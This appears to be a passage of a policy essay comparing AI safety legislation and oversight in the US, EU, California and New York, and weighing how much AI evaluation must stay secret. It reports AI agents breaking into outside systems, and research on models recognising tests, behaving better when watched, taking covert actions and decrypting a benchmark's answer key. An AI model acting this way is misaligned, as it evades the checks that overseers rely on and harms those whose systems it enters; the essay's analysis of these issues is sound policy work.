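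The Senate's version of the idea is the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced on 26 February. MeriTalk reported that it would establish CAISI in law and have government scientists develop voluntary standards, methods for simulated attacks, and safeguards against AI-enabled weapons. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it did not become law.

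A third bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would require CAISI's evaluations before release to measure how well a model can do AI research on its own. George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, announced it at the end of August. CAISI could also ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much development work AI completes without human review. Whitesides argues that Washington is "essentially flying blind" about this.

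These figures would be useful to the government. METR and Anthropic disagreed in November over this kind of automation. But CAISI could only request the figures. According to MeriTalk, Harrigan's office said that participation in the evaluations would remain voluntary and that the bill creates no new mandates for companies. A developer with alarming figures could therefore decline to take part.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would establish a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In September they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" and citing recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked into outside systems. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House speaker Mike Johnson had by then signalled that the House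 would not act on AI before the November elections.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have produced the most detailed American proposals. On 4 June, two days after Trump signed the executive order on testing, they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), they split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety rules for the most powerful models became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July.

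The table compares the FRONTIER Act with the earlier draft. It draws on the Act's text, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft and, for the frequency of the draft's audits, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

| Provision | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years; further duties above $5 billion and $10 billion |
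| Overseer | CAISI, with $100 million a year for 2027–2029 | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Audit powers | Licensed private verifiers check every six months whether a company follows its safety framework and whether the framework is adequate | Independent auditors check compliance every year; for the largest companies, licensed verifiers also judge adequacy at least every six months |
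| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours to the Under Secretary, and within 24 hours to law enforcement if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Confidentiality | Companies may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar grounds, plus risk-prevention mechanisms; companies must justify redactions; verifiers' reports are exempt from freedom of information requests |
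| Reports to Congress | Studies by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, including one on the security of model weights | A yearly summary of incidents without company names, every emergency order within three days, and a yearly GAO report on the market for verifiers |
| State laws | Bars state laws aimed at model development for three years | Bars new state duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, with no end date |

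The duty to submit in the FRONTIER Act would require letting in private verifiers, known as independent verification organisations. The Act would not oblige anyone to give a model to a government institute before release. The verifiers would have a right to the unredacted records, staff and systems they reasonably need, which is a stronger position than Apollo's at OpenAI, where the company chooses which employees Apollo may interview.

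A verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier would have seven days to judge whether the reply was adequate. The bill provides fines of up to $1 million a day for a developer that does not reply. It sets no separate fine for an inadequate reply, although the Under Secretary could make some corrections mandatory by regulation.

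The developer would still hire the verifier, which raises doubts about the verifier's independence. To address this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems. They would have less reason to fear lawsuits, because people harmed by a model could sue the verifier that assessed it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

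Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Weighing benefits against possible deaths is a political judgement as well as a technical one. The British business committee would have ministers who answer to Parliament make it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have private firms make it first, under rules written by an appointed official.

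The bill also relies on a measure that may become outdated. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power. Supporters see the thresholds as a strength. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, argued in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that it reaches only a handful of companies and spares start-ups.

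### What Congress would learn from the FRONTIER Act

The public would learn more than it does now. Before or at release, developers would have to publish their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outsiders took part. They would also have to describe and justify each redaction, and knowingly making a false statement in these reports would be illegal.

Under one exception, a developer that releases a model only to partners who have agreed to keep it confidential for security reasons could delay publishing until the wider release, provided the Under Secretary has the report. A restricted launch like that of Mythos 5.1 could qualify, so the public might learn nothing about the testing while the model was already in use.

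Congress would receive little information about individual models. From January 2028 the Under Secretary would send it a yearly report on serious incidents, "anonymized and aggregated" and without trade secrets or security details. A committee could see that incidents had doubled without learning which company was responsible. The GAO would examine whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent of the industry, but the bill does not require it to check the quality of their assessments.

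Under the bill, state attorneys general who opt in could receive the verifiers' assessment reports and ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they think is too broad. The bill gives congressional committees neither right. Committees could still use their existing power to subpoena documents, since an exemption from freedom of information requests does not bind Congress.

Congress would learn much more when the government restricted a model. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of fact and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on a new finding. Within three days of any order, four congressional committees would receive a copy, the basis for the order and any technical assessment, all unclassified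 as far as possible.

These rules address much of the criticism of the Fable 5 directive. The secretary would have to identify the danger and the conditions for lifting the restriction, and would bear the burden of proof at a hearing. The bill would also make this procedure the only lawful way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

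But two gaps remain. An official who cited a smaller danger, or foreign policy, could still try to use export controls. Courts also could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except in constitutional challenges. A provisional order as short as the 19-day directive against Anthropic could end without any judge examining it, though Congress would know about it by the third day.

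### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei set out principles for a law in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

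This goes further than the FRONTIER Act in controlling how fast companies develop models. It would also require Anthropic's competitors to do some of what Anthropic now does voluntarily, such as hosting METR.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Sacks has a point about incentives, since Anthropic can afford auditors that a small company cannot and already knows how to work with them. The objection is weaker against rules with high spending thresholds, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI development can pay for an audit. The proposed wait would also apply first to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

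Companies can also capture a voluntary scheme such as the White House framework, whose draft some of them saw but the public did not. They lobby over bills too, but their rivals and critics can read the text and object before the vote.

### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for new language on containing models and a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September. By mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a recombined package. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

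Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico.

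The bills would be hard to pass without Republican support. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and they will not have the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto in either chamber. Trump has dismissed the urgency of federal AI rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government. Democratic committee chairs can investigate AI companies without a new law, however. They have promised to do so, and they will control their committees' subpoenas from January.

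## What existing laws let legislatures and the public see

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, but Congress and the UK Parliament have not. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) are in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three entitle some public body to information that companies used to share only voluntarily, but they give legislators much less.

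A single example makes the laws easier to compare. Suppose a company's testers discover that an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Who must the company tell, what can the public read, and does any of this information reach elected representatives?

### What a company must tell the European AI Office

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union amended the 2024 AI Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text. The Act's strictest rules for models are in Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. Companies that put these models on the European market must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, document attempts to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find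 and protect the models from theft. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

Article 55 does not require a company to report a test result just because it is alarming. The testers in the example have found an ability, but nobody has been harmed, so there is probably no incident to report. The company records the finding in documentation that the AI Office can request.

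A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills much of this gap. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Under the code's safety chapter, a company gives the AI Office a model report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report sets out the risks the company assessed, the results and its reasons for going ahead, and the finding belongs in it. The company has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company that does not sign has to satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

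The code also covers internal controls. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. This resembles the three lines that Schuett recommended. Companies must describe the allocation in their safety frameworks, so the AI Office can find out who should have acted on the finding. This helps with Bovens's problem of many hands.

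If the documents are not enough, the Commission has powers that Britain's AISI lacks. Article 91 lets it request any further information it needs to judge compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or have independent experts do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

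It is less clear whether all this applies before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary by the lawyer Zhang Ying, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's models were in internal testing when they broke into Hugging Face. A company that makes an alarming discovery and never releases the model might therefore have no obligations to the AI Office. But Article 55 refers to risks from the "development" of models as well as from their sale and use, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Commission has the better policy argument, since a model can do damage before anyone sells it, but a company with a lot at stake could reasonably challenge the Commission's view in court.

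### The Commission starts asking questions

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents AI companies in dealings with the office. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later said about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about twenty had received questions on copyright and training data.

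According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission asked what access companies give to outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations. It also asked how they keep people or other AI systems from stealing a model and how they monitor its use after release. British MPs have been trying since 2024 to find out whether developers make the changes that AISI requests. The AI Office can require a company to answer a very similar question and fine it for a misleading answer.

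The public learned much less. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission said on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies but would not name them or their countries. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) carried the interview, published on 9 October, in which Virkkunen first named OpenAI and Anthropic. Withholding their names had protected little, because both companies had already announced the incidents that prompted the questions.

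On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had been filing incident reports, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). One reason she gave was that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. Anthropic, for example, took about seven months to find one of its own intrusions. Even with a legal duty to report, the Commission learned of some incidents from the newspapers, as MPs did when AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1, but it can at least compel companies to answer its follow-up questions.

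Virkkunen also told reporters that the Act obliges companies to have outside experts test very capable models. Article 55 mentions evaluation and adversarial testing but not outside experts. The detailed expectation comes from the code, so a company that has not signed the code could dispute it. The Commission sent guidance on external evaluation along with its requests, which should make that harder to dispute.

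Testing a model is harder than requesting information about it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was still building secure environments for examining the most advanced models and had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support evaluations. In the meantime, the Commission depends heavily on companies' written documentation.

### How much of this reaches the European Parliament

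Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, covers information received under Article 55. It requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, public and national security, and the effectiveness of inspections and audits. According to Recital 167 in the Act's preamble, this is meant to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Deletion reduces the risk of a leak, but a parliamentary inquiry two years later might find that some of the evidence no longer exists.

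Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information, which could include the testers' finding, with regulators in other countries under a suitable confidentiality agreement. The article does not mention the European Parliament. The Parliament can still ask for the finding, but the Act sets out no procedure for providing it.

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) can still use their general powers under the EU treaties to question the Commission, which has to reply, and to set up committees of inquiry into suspected maladministration. After Anthropic revealed its Mythos model, an MEP asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules on advanced models. Virkkunen answered that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The answer gave MEPs useful information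 about resources but, like the totals that British ministers give Parliament, none about any particular model.

The Parliament has more control over the rules. When the Commission uses delegated powers to change them, such as by altering what technical documentation companies must keep, the Parliament has three months to object. It can also revoke those powers. MEPs can therefore affect what the AI Office collects, although the Act does not entitle them to read it. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires the Commission to report periodically to the Parliament on how the law is working.

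A member state's government has better access to information than an MEP. The AI Office must consult the European AI Board, where national governments are represented, before it evaluates a model. If the Act's scientific panel of independent experts raises an alert about a model, the office must tell the Board what it does in response. Some governments may then inform their own parliaments, but the Act doesn't require them to.

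Article 75d, which the July amendments added, requires the AI Office to publish its decisions, including the company's name and any penalty, when it finds that an AI system under its supervision (a product such as a chatbot) breaks the rules. The articles on enforcement against model providers contain no matching duty, an omission that is hard to explain. The Commission could therefore fine a company for hiding test results about the model underlying its chatbot without having to tell the public. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the authorities will probably publicise some cases anyway.

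### What California publishes and what it keeps confidential

SB 53 requires more public disclosure about released models than the AI Act does. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report.

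If the company in the example releases its model, a summary of the finding should therefore become public, provided the company's framework treats the finding as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set the same threshold of deaths, injuries and damage for such a risk. Under SB 53, giving a third party the model to use counts as a release unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A limited launch to approved partners, like that of Mythos 5.1, would therefore seem to require a public report in California, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the developer wait.

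The company may redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but has a defence if it acted reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

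The law treats a model that stays inside the company very differently from one that is released. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This leaves much less doubt about unreleased models than European law does. But the office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law.

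The California Legislature may not see the summaries of internal risk either. SB 53 allows the emergency office and the attorney general to send it individual incident reports and whistleblower reports, after they "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security, but does not include the summaries in what they can send. Beginning in 2027, the Legislature will also receive a yearly report on incidents and another on whistleblower reports, both anonymised and aggregated, but neither has to cover the summaries. Legislators who wanted to know about the finding in the example would have to rely on their general powers to investigate, and officials could cite the need-to-know rule in reply.

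Companies will probably file few incident reports. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, but most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would qualify only under that exception. The yearly total could therefore be zero, and accurate, even after incidents like those of summer 2026.

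An earlier version of SB 53 would have made more information public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing, lists changes made to address opponents' concerns since the committee had last approved the bill. Lawmakers removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. They limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped annual independent audits, which would have started in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the committee's earlier analysis, *SB 53*.

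Anthropic supported the bill and several business groups opposed it. The changes may have been necessary to pass any law, especially since the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. But it was a bad time to lose the auditors, because they could have checked the summaries that the public cannot read.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after amendment

New York took a similar approach. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the original act would have required large developers to make their unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. An independent auditor would have checked every year whether developers followed them, and each developer would have published a summary.

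Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. New York's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports and its definition of catastrophic risk are now identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a released model, the public in New York should therefore learn about the finding the same way as in California.

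The main difference is that a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, rather than the attorney general, will receive companies' reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that the attorney general keeps some enforcement powers. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and help pay for it, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50.

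California's emergency office has only narrow power to make regulations under SB 53. The New York office can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and could use them to ask for more detail than California gets. How much New Yorkers learn will depend a good deal on officials who have not yet started work, and on whether Congress overrides state laws first.

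### Who receives what

The table follows Osborne Clarke's text of the AI Act and the California Legislature's text of SB 53. The New York column relies mainly on Morrison Foerster and MultiState. "Code" means the duty comes from the EU's code of practice.

| Type of information | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | AI Office; public summary if necessary to assess or reduce risk (code) | Public, with justified redactions | Public, on the same model as California |
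| Test results for a released model | AI Office, in a model report; public summary if necessary (code) | Public summary | Public summary |
| Risks of a model used only inside the company | AI Office can ask, but the Act's reach before release is disputed | Emergency office, in confidence | Depends partly on the new office's rules |
| Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Emergency office; another authority if danger is imminent | Financial services office |
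| Individual cases sent to the legislature | No specific provision in the articles on model enforcement | Incident and whistleblower reports, if officials choose | Depends on the new office and the legislature's general powers |

### Secrecy created by law

Article 78 and SB 53's records exemption show that a statute can create secrecy as well as openness. A British minister who refuses to say whether AISI tested a model is using discretion and can reverse that decision the next day, as Narayan more or less did in July. An official in Brussels with the same kind of information is legally required to protect it. California's emergency office has even less discretion, because the need-to-know rule applies to every internal summary, whether or not it contains anything sensitive.

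Without these laws, though, the information might never have left the company. It is better for a regulator to read an alarming result in confidence than for nobody outside the company to read it, and companies would probably have fought harder against duties to hand over material that any competitor could then request. The problem is how broadly the clauses apply. The California Legislature had to justify its exemption because the state constitution requires findings whenever a law limits public access to official records. It found that reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold some passages for some time, but it doesn't explain why a summary should stay exempt after the company has fixed the problem or published the result itself.

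Other provisions favor disclosure. The most useful to the public is California's requirement that companies publish results at release, together with the ban on misleading statements. A company that left the finding out of its transparency report, or described it as minor, would risk a lawsuit, and court cases are mostly public. California's case against OpenAI, for example, made the allegation of 80 incidents public before the first yearly report to the Legislature was due. Companies must also justify redactions, so readers can at least tell what kind of information is missing.

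Whistleblowers matter most for models that stay inside the company. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates. This gives staff much of what the OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees asked for in 2024, but amendments to the bill removed protection for contractors. Anthropic's biological weapons filters failed for 11 months on platforms that contractors used.

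The AI Office accepts anonymous reports from people who work with model companies, including contractors, and can ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Businesses that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer. Members of the public also have a complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties of model providers. All of these channels lead to the AI Office, which treats what it receives as confidential, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms. They therefore inform the regulator, but not MEPs or the public.

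Modest amendments could fix the worst of these gaps. The EU could require publication of decisions about AI models, as it already does for AI systems. California could add internal-risk summaries to the reports that officials may send to the Legislature. It could also include the number of summaries received in the yearly report. Legislators would then know there were summaries to ask about, and the number would reveal no company's secrets.

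## How much of the testing has to stay secret

California keeps whole summaries confidential because some passages might be dangerous. Whether that is necessary depends on what would go wrong if each part became public. Governments and companies give five main reasons for confidentiality: a report could contain hazardous detail, published test questions could end up in a model's training data, competitors could learn trade secrets, companies or foreign governments could stop cooperating, and a test could reveal what intelligence agencies know. These are all good reasons to keep something secret, but how much they apply varies widely between the test content, results, participants, decisions and rules.

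### Test content and the problem of contamination

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon needs an answer key, and that key is a partial guide to making the weapon. If the US government's hacking benchmark draws on security flaws that the NSA knows about and other governments do not, publishing the tasks would reveal those flaws.

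Hiding the questions also keeps a test accurate. Language models learn from text collected from the web, so a published test can end up in a later model's training data, which researchers call contamination. That model may then score well from memory.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam tested whether models had memorized answers to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 coding problems from real open-source projects. They gave models a description of each bug but none of the code, and asked which file needed fixing. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time, but at most 53% of the time for bugs from projects outside the benchmark. The gap suggests that models remembered some of the answers, although they may also have known the benchmark's popular projects well for other reasons.

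OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in February 2026. It explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks.

Encrypting the answers is no longer a reliable defence either. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 hard questions that a model answers by searching the web, and its public answer key is encrypted. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude answered 11 of the questions using leaked material. In nine cases it came across the answer online. In the other two it suspected that it was taking a test, worked out which one, then found and decrypted the key. The 11 questions hardly changed the overall score, but a stronger model might do this more often.

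Published records of past tests can also distort how later models behave. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that an early version of the model sometimes acted as if it were in a fictional scenario from one of the company's safety experiments. Anthropic had published transcripts of the experiment, and they had ended up in the model's training data.

These findings justify keeping questions, answer keys and transcripts private while a test is in use. Once the test is retired, testers can publish many of these, provided the material isn't hazardous. The findings do not justify hiding what a test measures, how testers mark it or what score triggers action. For example, reading OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking does not make a model better at breaking into well-defended systems.

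### Models that recognise tests

Secrecy does less to stop models from recognizing that they are being tested, which they can often do even when they have never seen the questions. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which.

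The score measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

Secrecy matters because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3. But the researchers found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over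 to real use.

By February 2026, Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model remarked so often that it was being tested, according to the model's system card. Apollo had seen no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests.

More realistic tests might fix this, and OpenAI attempted one by replaying its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. A new set of secret questions would not fix it, because the models were reacting to how artificial the situation looked. Testers have reason to hide exactly how they disguise a test, since a published list of giveaways could help later models recognise tests. But how often a model recognised the tests should be public, because readers need that figure to judge how far to trust its good behaviour.

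### Results and decisions

Publishing a test result is usually much less dangerous than publishing the transcript behind it. AISI disclosed that its testers needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. This gave the public important information about the safeguards without revealing how to get past them.

One exception is a finding that a model already on sale gives unusually good help with a particular weapon, because announcing it would tell anyone who wanted that weapon which model to use. If the developer can fix the safeguards, the tester should wait for the fix before publishing. For an open model there may be no fix, since nobody can recall the copies, and the tester may have to leave out the detail permanently. In both cases a regulator can still know the full result, and the public can know that the tester found a serious problem.

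Decisions need even less protection. Officials will argue more frankly about a model if they know their emails won't appear in the press a week later, and a description of a fix can point attackers to the original weakness, but neither is a reason to hide the outcome for long. Once a developer has released a model, the public can be told, for example, that the tester asked for three changes and the developer made two, one of which nobody checked.

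### Which models, and whose trust

A company has a commercial reason to keep an unannounced model's name secret, but that reason ends at launch. Although details of how the company built the model can stay valuable for years, a tester can report what the model does without describing its architecture.

It is harder to judge the claim that companies and governments will stop cooperating if testers disclose what they learn. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that relationships of trust let the institute test models from across the industry. Companies give that access voluntarily, so he has to take their wishes seriously.

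Trust between governments also matters, but secrecy does not always protect it. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked companies in September to hold new models back from AISI, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek report of Politico's story. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

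That may be a sensible reason to make Britain wait, but it hardly justifies keeping the policy secret. British ministers had promised Parliament a first look at new models, and they could have corrected the promise sooner if Washington had published the rule. Both governments probably lost some trust because of the secrecy.

The names of the trusted partners, who get early access to a covered model, are the hardest case. Competitors could use a published list to identify a developer's customers, and thieves could use it to find a powerful model. But there are also reasons for disclosure, because officials choose the partners and early access can be worth a lot of money. The government could publish the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry, and let an auditor see the names.

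### Rules and criteria

Outsiders have tried harder to see the rules of the White House framework than any other part of American testing, and these rules are also the part with the weakest reasons for secrecy. The June order classifies the hacking benchmark and its threshold but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out. The order requires the framework to cover matters such as confidentiality, insider risk, protection of intellectual property, and limits on how the government may use a model. A developer deciding whether to hand over its most valuable product would learn a great deal from these terms, while a hacker would learn almost nothing.

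Even the definition of a covered model may contain little that is sensitive. Several people briefed at the White House told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that the term means a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". If they are right, publishing the definition would mostly expose the government to criticism that it is vague.

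A better argument for keeping the threshold secret is that a developer who knows exactly where it is can train a model to land just below it. But the order allows officials to share the threshold with developers, who are best placed to game the rules, and the largest companies have seen the framework.

### What secrecy costs

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a hidden evaluation doesn't build trust, which is its most basic purpose. A second opinion on a company's safety claims is useful to the public only if people can tell who gave it and on what grounds. Cato accepts that the government should withhold anything that would help with a cyberattack, but it wants officials to do this through specific restrictions and to publish the definitions and criteria.

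Testing can make a model safer even if it doesn't make anyone more confident in it. AISI has found many vulnerabilities that companies fixed before release, and those fixes protect people who have never heard of AISI. Cato therefore goes too far when it implies that a secret framework is worse than none. But it is right that outsiders cannot tell a thorough secret test from a careless one, and this causes several practical problems.

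One drawback of secret testing is that outside researchers cannot repeat the work. Scientists normally trust a result more after an independent group gets the same answer. Secret testing allows a limited version of this, in which a second cleared team runs its own tests, as the British and American institutes did together in 2024. Even that became harder when the US government asked companies to keep models from AISI.

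Errors in a test also survive longer when few people can inspect it. SWE-bench Verified was about as open as a test can be, and human reviewers had already screened every problem. Yet after it had been in wide use for about 18 months, OpenAI's engineers re-examined 138 problems that o3 did not solve reliably and found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or descriptions, including tests that rejected correct solutions. A classified test might get better reviewers, but it will get far fewer of them. Openness let models memorise the benchmark, but it also let anyone check it. A tester who keeps a test secret needs to replace that outside checking, for example by paying outsiders with clearances to look for mistakes.

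People may also suspect favouritism whatever the government decides. They may think a developer has friends in the White House if officials clear its model, or that officials hold a grudge if they restrict it, as they did with Fable 5. An honest official can answer either charge only by pointing to a rule that existed beforehand. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit suing for the framework, says the administration has a record of playing companies off against one another and retaliating against AI companies that refuse certain uses of their technology.

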